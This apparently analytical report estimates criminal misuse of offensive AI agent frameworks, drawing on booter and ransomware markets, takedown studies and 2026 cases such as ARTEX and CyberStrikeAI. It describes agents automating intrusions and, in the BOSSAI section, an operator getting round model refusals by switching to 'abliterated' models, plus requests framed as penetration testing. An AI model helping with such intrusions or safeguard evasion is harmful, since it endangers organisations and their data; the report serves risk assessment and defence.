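Someone with leaked ransomware still has to operate it and break into a victim's network. Criminal services do some or all of this work, so a few people can build attacks that many others pay to use. The history of these services shows how many customers they attract and how quickly attacks resume after police act against the sellers.

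### Denial-of-service attacks for sale

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. A month of attacks strong enough to disrupt a home connection or an unprotected website typically costs $10 to $20, according to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues). Operators often present their sites as tools for testing servers, but customers use them mostly for illegal attacks (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the Aftermath*). Teenagers, for example, have used booters to disrupt online exams at their schools and knock opponents out of games.

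A single seller can supply an enormous number of attacks. A 19-year-old in Britain ran Titaniumstresser, which customers reportedly used for 1.7 million attacks. The operator personally carried out 594, or about one in every 2,900. Collier and colleagues also examined the attack logs of three other booters:

| Booter | Period of the log | Attacks | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| booter.io | March to September 2014 | 285,414 | about 1,700 |
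| vDOS | May to July 2016 | 169,845 | about 2,000 |
| Webstresser | October 2017 to February 2018 | 412,059 | about 3,100 |

The number of customers is harder to establish. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 550,000 users for a single booter, with prices from €25 to €19,999. The court documents mention only hundreds of attacks since 2022. They may cover just a fraction of the attacks, but the user figure probably includes many people who registered and never bought anything.

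Vu and colleagues had better data because they hosted the page that police displayed on seized booter sites. Between December 2022 and July 2023, it received visits from 653,107 internet addresses. This is a very rough guide to the number of customers, because some visitors may only have been curious and one person can appear under several addresses. The visitors do not seem to have been very skilled, since under 3% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the user's address, and none came through Tor, a free anonymity network.

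There were far fewer sellers. The 48 booters that police seized in December 2022 were about half of those operating, so there were roughly a hundred in all. That number overstates how many people could build one, because small booters often resell attacks from larger ones. Ten suppliers handled 97% of the automated requests that the researchers saw arrive at the seized sites. Two booters accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported.

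An estimate based on how many people can build an attack tool would therefore miss nearly everyone who might use it. But the number of booter customers isn't a direct estimate of how many people would misuse agent frameworks. A typical booter attack lasts five to ten minutes, and many customers wrongly believe these attacks are legal. Fewer people would knowingly break into a company, but price wouldn't deter anyone from using a free framework.

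### Ransomware partnerships

In many ransomware gangs, the operators supply the ransomware, and partners called affiliates break into victims' networks, use it there, and share the ransom with the operators. The "customers" in this market therefore still need to know how to break in, which is the part an offensive agent framework automates.

*Showing the Receipts* (2024) traced more than $700 million in ransom payments and examined how operators and affiliates divided them. Affiliates tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms. This suggests that people who can break into a rich company's network are scarcer than ransomware. If agent frameworks make such break-ins easy, the affiliates' share should fall.

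Ransom income is very unevenly distributed. Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont (2018), in *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, traced at least $12.8 million paid to 35 ransomware families between 2013 and mid-2017, and found that a few families received most of the money. Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, compiled data on 13,500 payments worth $101 million to more than 87 criminal actors. The average was about $7,500 per payment, but income per payment differs greatly between ransomware partnerships and the cheaper ransomware sold as a commodity, so the average is a poor guide to what any one actor receives per payment.

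Each study's total includes only the payments its researchers could identify, and their methods improved, so the rise from $12.8 million to $700 million does not measure the growth of ransomware. The uneven distribution is more useful for an estimate, because it means the harm from a new framework could depend heavily on whether one of the few highly successful gangs adopts it.

Criminals can also buy many other parts of an attack. *Plug and Prey?* followed eight anonymous online markets over six years and found that most parts of common criminal business models were for sale in some form. So some people who use a free framework maliciously would otherwise have bought these services.

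### How long a takedown lasts

Collier and colleagues measured the effect of police action using five years of data from decoy machines. The decoys posed as misconfigured servers that attackers could use to amplify their traffic, and recorded the victim's address whenever someone tried to use them. The researchers also collected the running totals of attacks that booters display to impress customers. They used the trend and the season to model how many attacks to expect each week, then checked whether the actual number fell below that after arrests, trials and takedowns.

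Court trials had no consistent effect, and taking down one booter reduced attacks only briefly, but wider action reduced them for longer. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after the forum HackForums closed its booter market in October 2016. When the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same operation using five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary fall, and one booter soon returned under a new domain name.

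Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation, which seized 48 booters on 14 December 2022 and 11 in May 2023. They compared four sources of attack data, including figures from Netscout, a company that sells protection against such attacks. The final column below shows their regression coefficients converted to percentages.

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall | Fall allowing for trend and season |
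|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, types of attack common among booters | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

The booters' totals are about a thousand times higher than the decoys'. The decoys record only some types of attack, and booter operators have a reason to exaggerate. The percentage falls are easier to compare, but they still range from 13% to 43%, so a researcher with only one of these sources could have judged the operation a minor setback or a major success, depending on the source.

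Attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues describe this as about the same as the recovery in 2018, although the earlier study put that recovery at ten weeks or more. The seizures may not have caused all of the fall, because two of the four sources also show significantly fewer attacks around Christmas 2021, when there was no such operation. The second round of seizures had no significant effect.

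The seizures hurt individual booters more than the market as a whole. Of the 48 booters seized in the first round, 23 never returned. The other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours, but their new sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. The customers remained, and small new booters replaced much of the lost supply.

Discouraging customers can also work. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds and stopped attacks on British targets from growing for six months, while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended.

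Police still have to return to the same services. They seized a NightmareStresser domain in 2022 and another in September 2026. In June 2026 they acted against StealC, a service that supplies password-stealing malware (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Less than five months later, StealC was among the targets of another operation (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

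Taking an agent framework off GitHub would probably reduce attacks less than seizing a booter does. A booter's customers lose the service at once, while copies of a framework can stay online, as some copies of CyberStrikeAI did. Withdrawing a framework after criminals adopt it may therefore not reduce attacks for even the six to thirteen weeks that the wider police operations achieved.

### How a criminal technique grows

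Most criminal techniques never become common. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, explain why by treating cybercriminals as entrepreneurs. Their account has six stages:

1. Preconditions make the crime possible, such as vulnerable systems and a way to reach them.
2. Barriers to entry, such as skill or equipment, keep most people out.
3. Paths to scale let those who get in turn a few successful crimes into many.
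4. Bottlenecks slow this growth, for example when criminals have trouble getting paid.
5. Weak defenders leave the crime room to grow because they are absent, slow or unable to act.
6. Saturation ends the growth, as criminals compete for the same victims or resources.

Criminals also have to pay for growth out of their profits. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

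A free agent framework helps with some stages much more than others:

| Stage | What the framework eases | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | combining a model with attack tools | access to a capable model and to vulnerable systems |
| Barriers to entry | much of the skill needed to break in | the cost of running the model, and knowing how to avoid arrest |
| Paths to scale | attacking many targets at once | choosing victims worth attacking, and finding partners to trust |
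| Bottlenecks | routine upkeep of code and servers | collecting and laundering money |
| Weak defenders | finding neglected systems before their owners fix them | detection, arrests and closed model accounts |
| Saturation | very little | competition for the same weak systems |

The most important remaining limit is cashing out, which means turning stolen data or access into money that is safe to spend. In 2017, for example, PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which cut the booters' revenue significantly and pushed them towards cryptocurrency.

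Suppose a gang breaks into 10 companies a month but has only enough people to negotiate with 4 of them and launder the ransoms. If a framework raises the number of break-ins to 100, the gang still collects 4 ransoms, so an estimate that multiplied its income by ten would be badly wrong. Its income could rise, though, because it can now choose the 4 richest victims from 100. It could also sell its access to the other 96 companies to criminals who specialise in extortion. Agents may eventually do some of the negotiating.

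Attackers who want to destroy data, like NotPetya's operators, don't face this bottleneck. The same framework could let them damage all 100 companies if the attacks work. A framework may help destructive attackers more than it helps thieves, because it removes the work of breaking in but not the work of getting paid. This is another reason to consider a higher destructive share than past crime suggests.

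The tedious work of running a criminal business also limits supply. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe how the underground economy has industrialised around shared infrastructure, causing boredom and alienation. Somebody has to maintain the servers and deal with customers, and agents are well suited to at least some of this work. If they do it reliably, the supply of criminal services could grow even if the number of skilled criminals does not.

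Saturation, which held back Mirai's operators, is harder to predict for agents, because the limit itself moves if they find new flaws.

### What criminals write about AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of such changes in underground forum posts. They used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, spanning more than 15 years.

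They first described two possible futures. In the more extreme one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can run software that does the work of a criminal gang. This would change cybercrime as much as the rise of criminal services did. In the milder one, "vibercrime", criminals use AI mainly to write code and handle routine tasks. More beginners may join and skilled people may work faster, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same.

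The researchers searched for discussions containing terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means getting a model to write software from plain-language requests. They kept the 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. A program sorted these into 122 topics. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 threads closely. Of these, 300 came from random samples spread across forums and dates, 300 from samples spread across topics, and 2,603 from a language model's search for discussions of AI coding and hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

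About 80% of the threads that the language model picked were relevant, but it almost always miscategorized them. Its selection also made AI coding look far more common on the forums than it was, so the random samples were essential. An analyst who uses a model to search for AI misuse could easily overestimate how common it is in the same way.

The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Criminals advertised chatbots with no safety restrictions, such as WormGPT, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was little more than an unrestricted ChatGPT. The researchers found no credible accounts of people using AI to find new vulnerabilities. Beginners got little from coding assistants because they could not tell why the code failed, and ready-made attack scripts were easier to use. People who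 could already program saved some time, mostly on ordinary software tasks.

AI made more difference to bulk fraud, where each attempt earns very little, so profit depends on volume. Forum members used it to fill websites with articles to earn advertising money, run fake social media accounts and talk to the victims of romance scams. Even there, they complained of falling returns. Google's AI summaries were taking visitors away from their websites, and some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots.

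The safety restrictions on mainstream models seem to have helped limit misuse. From late 2024, workarounds usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some people turned to open-weight models, but found them slower and much less capable. That protection will weaken as open-weight models improve.

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. From January, criminals began using Claude widely for programming, as legitimate companies were doing. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it without expertise. Many people announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Agents came up more often than before, mainly for running bots and doing dull administrative work. The researchers found elements of both of the futures they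 had described, but no evidence up to mid-2026 of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

### What the forums miss

Anyone can join the forums in the study, so they mainly show what beginners and small-time criminals are doing. States don't discuss their operations there, and the most capable criminal groups often talk in private, a gap Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. Even if ten such groups had used agents to break into companies, the forums might have contained no trace of it.

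Successful attackers on the forums may also keep quiet to protect their methods. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were giving criminals large gains, some of them would be selling tools, guides or help to others, as they have with earlier techniques. This argument is good for paid tools that are hard to use, but weaker for a free agent framework, because nobody needs to buy it and beginners can get answers from the model to many questions they would once have asked on a forum. Still, beginners posted many requests for free access to unrestricted chatbots, so a rush towards agent frameworks would probably have left some sign on the forums.

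The computer analysis could also have easily missed a new framework that came up in only a few threads, because it formed a topic only when it found at least ten similar threads. In a test on forum sections devoted to AI, it left 43.7% of threads without a topic. The risk of missing such a framework was greater in 2026, when the researchers read a much smaller sample.

Most importantly, the study's data end in July 2026, about when ARTEX appeared and before the large agent campaigns later that year. Some of the beginners' complaints may already be out of date. Beginners on the forums struggled because they could not find and fix errors, but the JadePuffer agent fixed a failed login by itself. The study covers mostly older tools, so it doesn't contradict the FBI's warning about unskilled users of ARTEX.

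The study is good evidence that general access to chatbots and coding assistants did not quickly turn large numbers of beginners into capable hackers. This is a reason to expect harmful use of a new framework to grow slowly among beginners at first, but that expectation should change quickly if later cases contradict it. The study does not support the same expectation for states or established gangs, which had the skills to benefit from AI and were mostly outside the data.

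## Offensive agent frameworks released in 2025 and 2026

Investigators have linked several offensive agent frameworks to attacks, so estimates of misuse no longer have to rely entirely on evidence from older kinds of tools.

The weakest evidence of harmful use is forum posts in which criminals claim to have used a framework. A server running the framework is better evidence, but its owner may be an authorised tester. The best evidence is a confirmed intrusion in which investigators found the framework on the attacker's machine or recognised its activity on the victim's.

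### Which frameworks attackers have used

| Framework | Public release | First malicious use claimed | First confirmed intrusion | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentAGI | early 2025 | by November 2026 | none found | official warning |
| HexStrike AI | about July 2025 | late August 2025 | none found | forum posts |
| Villager | July 2025 | none found | none found | none |
| CyberStrikeAI | November 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | several intrusions |
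| ARTEMIS | December 2025 | none found | none found | none |
| CAIRN | probably before ARTEX | by November 2026 | none found | official warning |
| ARTEX | 26 July 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 | several intrusions |
| Hephaestus | unknown | by November 2026 | no dated case | a security company's observations |

"None found" is weaker than "never happened", since attackers rarely announce which tools they use.

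HexStrike AI connects a model to a large set of existing security tools. On 26 August 2025, the software company Citrix disclosed serious flaws in its NetScaler network devices. Within days, the security company Check Point found forum posts by people who claimed to be exploiting the flaws with HexStrike AI, some of whom offered hacked devices for sale. But attackers were also exploiting the flaws without it, and a seller may mention a fashionable tool to attract buyers. If the posts are true, harmful use began a month or two after the tool's release, but no intrusion using it has been confirmed.

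Villager caused similar alarm on even less evidence. A Chinese group called Cyberspike published it in July 2025 on the main download site for Python software, where it had about 11,000 downloads in two months. In September, the security company Straiker warned that criminals might adopt Villager as they had adopted Cobalt Strike. This warning was a forecast, so it does not count as a case of misuse.

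The evidence on PentAGI and CAIRN is second-hand. The Hacker News lists both among the tools behind the attacks that the Italian and Swiss authorities warned about in November 2026. The Swiss notice gives only ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples, so the other names presumably come from the Italian one. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) reports more than 700 copies of PentAGI that anyone could reach over the internet, but not how many belonged to attackers. Cisco Talos has also seen frameworks automate an entire attack. One example is Hephaestus, which its operators control through the messaging service Telegram.

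ARTEMIS, a research agent from Stanford University, has been public for about a year with no known misuse. There must be many more frameworks with no known misuse, because a framework usually makes the news only after somebody abuses it. The table also leaves out general-purpose agents such as Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, which people mostly install for ordinary work.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is the best documented of these frameworks. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that a Chinese security engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 put it on GitHub on 26 July 2026. The article takes the date from Censys, a company that scans the internet. The developer already had a scanning platform with more than 2,000 stars, so ARTEX had an audience from the start.

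An ARTEX operator supplies a target and an objective, and has little to do after that. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework records their findings and progress in a shared graph.

The FBI dates the first malicious use of ARTEX to August at the latest. In the best-known criminal case, attackers broke into South Korean financial institutions for profit and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI notes that ARTEX is good at finding systems that get less attention than a company's main applications, such as supplier portals, staff applications and old services.

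Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the largest known campaign to Storm-0940, Microsoft's name for a group aligned with the Chinese government. The attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, then attacked its customers. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's figures of more than 2,250 tenants (individual organisations' separate areas in Microsoft's cloud) and 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

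Sources disagree on whether the attackers gained access to 2,250 tenants or only tried to sign in, so it would be a mistake to record 2,250 victims. The FBI's alert of 13 November describes a compromise that "enabled access" to these tenants. YAC News, writing about the alert two weeks later, and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* both describe attempted sign-ins. At 2,900 attempts a minute, the attackers could have tried every tenant once in 47 seconds. The figure therefore reflects the attack's speed more than its harm, which depends on how many sign-ins succeeded.

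Some of the group's attacks succeeded, though Microsoft says most of the targeting failed. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the group had breached organisations in government, defence, finance and other sectors since September. In several cases, the attackers gained administrator-level access less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

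The agents may not have worked entirely alone either. The security company Huntress has its own data on the ConnectWise attack, and its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes scripted tools steered by an operator. Huntress considers this consistent with Microsoft's account.

Amazon found other groups using ARTEX. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, describes one campaign in which attackers stole credentials for AI services and used them to run the model that searched for more credentials. This let them avoid paying for the model, one of the few remaining costs of using a free framework. In another campaign, attackers used live deepfakes to try to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

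ARTEX works with many models, including Claude and GPT. Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies that investigators analysed. The FBI attributes their popularity to their balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when users describe the work as penetration testing. Refusals by American suppliers cannot have restrained these attackers much.

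Autumn-27 took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, 74 days after its release. In a statement, the developer denied any connection with the attacks and said that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing. Copies and a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, remained available. The software security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families of forks, some under new names.

YAC News reports that at least one ready-made ARTEX package on Docker Hub, a site for sharing software, had about 9,000 downloads and contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. There is no public report that anyone used the backdoor.

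The FBI's alert brings many of these cases together but does not independently confirm them, because most of its case details come from companies. Microsoft supplied the details on ConnectWise, and CrowdStrike, Zscaler and the European Union's response team, CERT-EU, supplied those on South Korea. An analyst who adds up cases from the alert, the companies' reports and the news stories could easily count the same attack three times.

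### CyberStrikeAI

A Chinese developer released CyberStrikeAI in November 2025. In March 2026 the security company Team Cymru reported that the tool had been running in January on a server used in a campaign against Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls. Amazon, which had investigated the campaign, counted more than 600 compromised firewalls in over 55 countries and described the attacker as Russian-speaking, financially motivated and of limited technical ability. The server is evidence that this attacker had CyberStrikeAI, but not of how many of the break-ins depended on it.

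The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought the project in late September 2026, and the next known campaign came within weeks. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that TrendAI, Trend Micro's business division, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. On one server, CyberStrikeAI had divided an operation among 44 agents that handled everything from reconnaissance to the written report. The agents also produced fake login pages in Japanese.

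In a short period that October, the agents probed at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, and wrote a report on each in the same format. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", meaning checks on whether suspected weaknesses were real. The 19 organisations are therefore confirmed targets, but not necessarily victims of break-ins.

In November, Kaspersky described a campaign against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. After breaking in, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI to go from reconnaissance to control of the victim's whole Windows network. This is stronger evidence than the January server, because it connects the framework to a specific stage of a successful attack.

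ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version in November, about two months after buying it, and advised users to question the safety of any forks.

### The Swiss and Italian warnings

Two European governments issued warnings on 24 November 2026. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre had just received its first reports of attacks carried out with the help of AI agents. According to its *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the victims include operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and the attackers succeeded in every known case.

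Two days later, the centre's head, Florian Schütz, gave slightly different numbers, counting five attacks, four of them successful, according to EconoTimes' *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches* (2026). None caused significant disruption. Constantin's *Swiss cyber chief* (2026) reports that three of the five attacks targeted infrastructure operators and that two of those three succeeded.

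Four of the five attempts reported to the Swiss centre succeeded, while most of Storm-0940's attempts failed. This difference probably reflects how the attempts were counted. Microsoft runs the cloud that Storm-0940 attacked, so it could see failed attempts as well as successful ones. The Swiss centre relied on reports from victims, who are far more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attack. The 80% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent's attack succeeds.

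The Swiss centre did not say which framework the attackers used, so these five cases count towards the total for offensive agent frameworks as a group but cannot be attributed to ARTEX or any other single release.

Italy's warning came from CSIRT Italia, the incident-response team of the national cybersecurity agency. Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme* (2026) reports that the team described agents that can compromise numerous systems within hours. The agency also issued six security rules and urged the heads of companies and public bodies to deal with outdated technology, according to Sky TG24's *Cybersecurity, come proteggere le aziende dagli attacchi hacker AI* (2026).

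In the campaigns the Italian team observed, agents combined minor weaknesses into complex attacks and wrote new malicious code as they went to get past the victim's defences. The team concluded that even loosely organised attackers can now achieve results that used to depend on skilled people. The FBI says much the same about ARTEX. These are judgements by experienced investigators, who did not report how many unskilled attackers succeeded.

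The attackers mostly used familiar methods. The Swiss centre mentions standard or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, and Schütz stressed that an agent cannot get into a system that has no flaw. TrendAI's researchers said much the same of the attacks on Japan: "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". If that remains true, attackers with frameworks will increasingly compete for the same badly maintained systems, as Mirai's operators did for routers and cameras.

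### What attackers build for themselves

Some attackers have agents that they did not download. Their attacks would happen even if no one published another framework, so an estimate of the harm added by publishing one has to account for them.

The most advanced known example is exploit_agent, a fully automated system built by the Russian-speaking hackers in Google's November 2026 report. People who can build such a system have little need for a free framework, so their victims belong in the baseline.

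Google's assessment of attackers changed quickly that autumn. According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the company wrote in September that more advanced attackers were beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in mid-November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that by then both state groups and criminals were increasingly adopting AI in their operations, including multi-agent systems.

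An agent system can be quick to build. CyberInsider reports that Google found one criminal had used several agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. It also describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prepared instructions for agents. If such people did not start from a published offensive framework, one would have saved them less than a day's work.

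*BOSSAI*, from the research team at the security company Acronis, describes a single operator in Taiwan who used the same approach to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and emergency services. The operator ran 12 agents with different, sometimes overlapping roles. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, including the theft of medical and personal data.

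Commercial models helped the operator build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese models also refused, and lectured the operator on cyber law. The operator had to switch to "abliterated" models (open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests) and ran them on local hardware. These were less capable and made many mistakes. The agents also produced more data than one person could handle, and they passed over a Honduran military base because they had classified it as out of scope.

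The way requests were presented may explain why the models refused even though the FBI found that Chinese models were popular with ARTEX users because they lacked visible safeguards. The FBI was describing requests framed as penetration testing, whereas BOSSAI's operator could not show the models any authorisation. An offensive framework may therefore help partly by making requests look like authorised work, which none of the benchmarks of agents' hacking skills was designed to measure.

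BOSSAI was only partly home-made, because it also used open-source penetration-testing agents. It shows what a determined individual can assemble when such components are already free. Without them, the operator might have reached fewer targets, or might have written the missing parts with the same commercial models used to build the rest.

The other two servers that TrendAI examined are a better comparison, because neither operator is known to have used a released offensive framework. On one, a human attacker used a language model to speed up planning and tool-making during a 24-day campaign. One intrusion yielded land records, passwords and emails. On the other, an experienced operator had AI write scripts and tools, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026.

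Of three attackers who used AI and carelessly exposed their servers, one used a released framework. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and the sample leaves out careful attackers. The other two cases do show that some AI-assisted attacks happen without a released framework.

### How soon misuse began

| Framework | First evidence of misuse | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | intrusions in August 2026 | 36 days at most |
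| HexStrike AI | forum posts in late August 2025 | a month or two |
| CyberStrikeAI | an attacker's server in January 2026 | about 3 months at most |
| PentAGI | official warning in November 2026 | almost 2 years at most |
| ARTEMIS | none found by December 2026 | about a year so far |
| Villager | none found by December 2026 | over 16 months so far |

Among frameworks with a confirmed intrusion, the lag therefore ranges from about a month to about three months. That range rests on two cases.

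For ARTEX, the lag would be 6 days if attackers started using it on 1 August and 36 days if they started on 31 August. It could be shorter, because the FBI dates misuse to "at least August". Greig's article on the alert says ARTEX was released in August, but the FBI says July and Censys gives an exact day in July, so the July date is safer to use.

PentAGI's figure is nearly useless because it measures the time until a government mentioned the tool, and attackers may have been using it for most of that period.

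Attackers took at least four months to start using the older security-testing tools with usable dates, while the median for leaked malware was 28 days. The timing for ARTEX is closer to that of leaked malware than to that of Sliver or Cobalt Strike. One explanation is that attackers have less to learn before they can use an agent framework. Another is that investigators now notice misuse sooner. Microsoft described the first misuse of Sliver 20 months after it happened, but reports of attacks with ARTEX were public within about two months. Misuse is also easier to notice when attackers leave their consoles open to the internet. Both explanations are probably partly right, but only the first would mean that attackers have become faster.

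Two cases are too few to establish a trend from the fall from three months for CyberStrikeAI to about one for ARTEX, particularly since the developers' existing audiences may have differed.

Of the six frameworks with release dates, two had a confirmed malicious use within three months, or three if forum posts count. That gives a chance of misuse between a third and a half, but it would be much lower if the list included obscure projects. For example, if 20 more working frameworks had appeared in the same period and attackers had ignored them all, the chance would be 2 in 26, or about 8%. A publisher who expects thousands of stars should use the higher figures, because attackers will hear about the release too.

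### Why stars and consoles are not counts of attackers

| Framework | Stars | Forks | Downloads | Copies visible online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | 1,500 to 2,000 in 10 weeks | 11 families | about 9,000 of one tampered package | 1,465 hosts, or over 1,600 consoles |
| CyberStrikeAI | 7,400 | over 1,300 | unknown | 21 addresses in early 2026 |
| HexStrike AI | about 1,800 by September 2025 | over 400 | unknown | unknown |
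| PentAGI | not compared | not compared | unknown | over 700 |
| Villager | unknown | unknown | about 11,000 in two months | unknown |

ARTEX received about a quarter as many stars as CyberStrikeAI, but the known harm from ARTEX is at least as serious. Many of the people who star an offensive framework are presumably students, defenders and journalists, and an attacker has no reason to publicly star a project before using it.

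Download counts are not a much better measure of use. The tampered ARTEX package had roughly 9,000 downloads, but only 62 installations were visible on the internet between 2 and 4 November, or one for every 145 downloads. Other installations were no doubt behind firewalls, and some people will have downloaded the package repeatedly or never started it. Counting every download as a user might overstate the number of users by a factor of ten or more.

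Consoles, the web pages from which operators control ARTEX, at least show that somebody has installed it. Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that Censys detected 1,465 hosts with exposed copies. The FBI reports more than 1,600 consoles for early November and expects the true total to be much higher, because scans cannot reach private networks. The two counts may differ because one host can run several consoles.

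Neither count separates attackers from testers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies appeared alongside other malicious tools. Cisco Talos also found ARTEX on the same machines as AdaptixC2 and other tools for phishing and remote control. This suggests that attackers were using those copies but does not prove it, because testers also keep such tools together.

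If only this tenth, about 147 hosts, belonged to attackers and each attacker ran three hosts, there would be 49 attackers. At the other extreme, if each of the 1,600 consoles belonged to a different attacker and as many again were hidden, there would be 3,200, about 65 times as many. Both numbers fit the same scan.

Changes over time are also ambiguous. The Swiss centre reports that the number of internet-accessible agents such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI almost doubled between October and late November. But Microsoft, Google and the FBI all wrote about ARTEX during those weeks, and many security teams probably installed it to study it. The growth does show that removing ARTEX from GitHub in early October did not stop new installations.

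### What the attackers wanted

These cases include at least eight campaigns in which attackers had frameworks that had been publicly released: South Korea, Storm-0940, the two that Amazon found, three with CyberStrikeAI, and BOSSAI. In most of them, the attackers seem to have wanted money, data or access, and investigators have not reported deliberate destruction in any.

Eight campaigns are too few to rule out destructive use. If the true share of campaigns aimed at destruction were 5%, the upper end of the starting range for criminal misuse, a sample of eight would still have a 66% chance of containing none. The sample is consistent with that range but does little to narrow it.

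An analyst could also have mistakenly counted a series of outages as destructive uses of ARTEX. The outages affected JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft Outlook, the US National Security Agency and American air traffic in November 2026, within days of the FBI's alert. An FBI official said that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to them, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

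Cisco Talos considers it highly likely that these frameworks will eventually carry out whole ransomware attacks by themselves. Attackers would still want money, but more victims could permanently lose their data, as JadePuffer's did when its agent failed to save the key needed to decrypt it. BOSSAI's operator had told the agents not to bother anyone with questions, and some of the systems they entered belonged to emergency services, where even an accidental outage could kill people.

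## How much use of general-purpose agents is malicious

Attackers are probably a tiny share of the people who use general-purpose agents, and such a small share is hard to measure.

Suppose an agent has 1 million users and 100 of them, or 0.01%, use it to attack others. A researcher who studied 1,000 randomly chosen users would have a 90% chance of finding no attackers. Automated detection can cover everyone, but it raises false alarms. If a detector catches 90 of the 100 attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other users, about 1,000 of the roughly 1,090 people it flags are innocent. An analyst who counted everyone flagged as an attacker would report a share of 0.109%, about eleven times the true figure.

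Someone therefore has to investigate the flagged accounts individually. Usually only the company that runs the model can do this, because it can see what users asked for.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a detailed study of this kind. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic banned other accounts in the same period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to compare with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques.

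Most of the activity was preparation. The users of 574 accounts, or 69%, had Claude help develop attack tools, usually malware, and 65% used it to disguise code or files. The users of only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network.

Each account received a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which product, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. Claude itself graded the users' technical skill. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A change within a selected group of banned accounts also doesn't show whether misuse became more common among all users.

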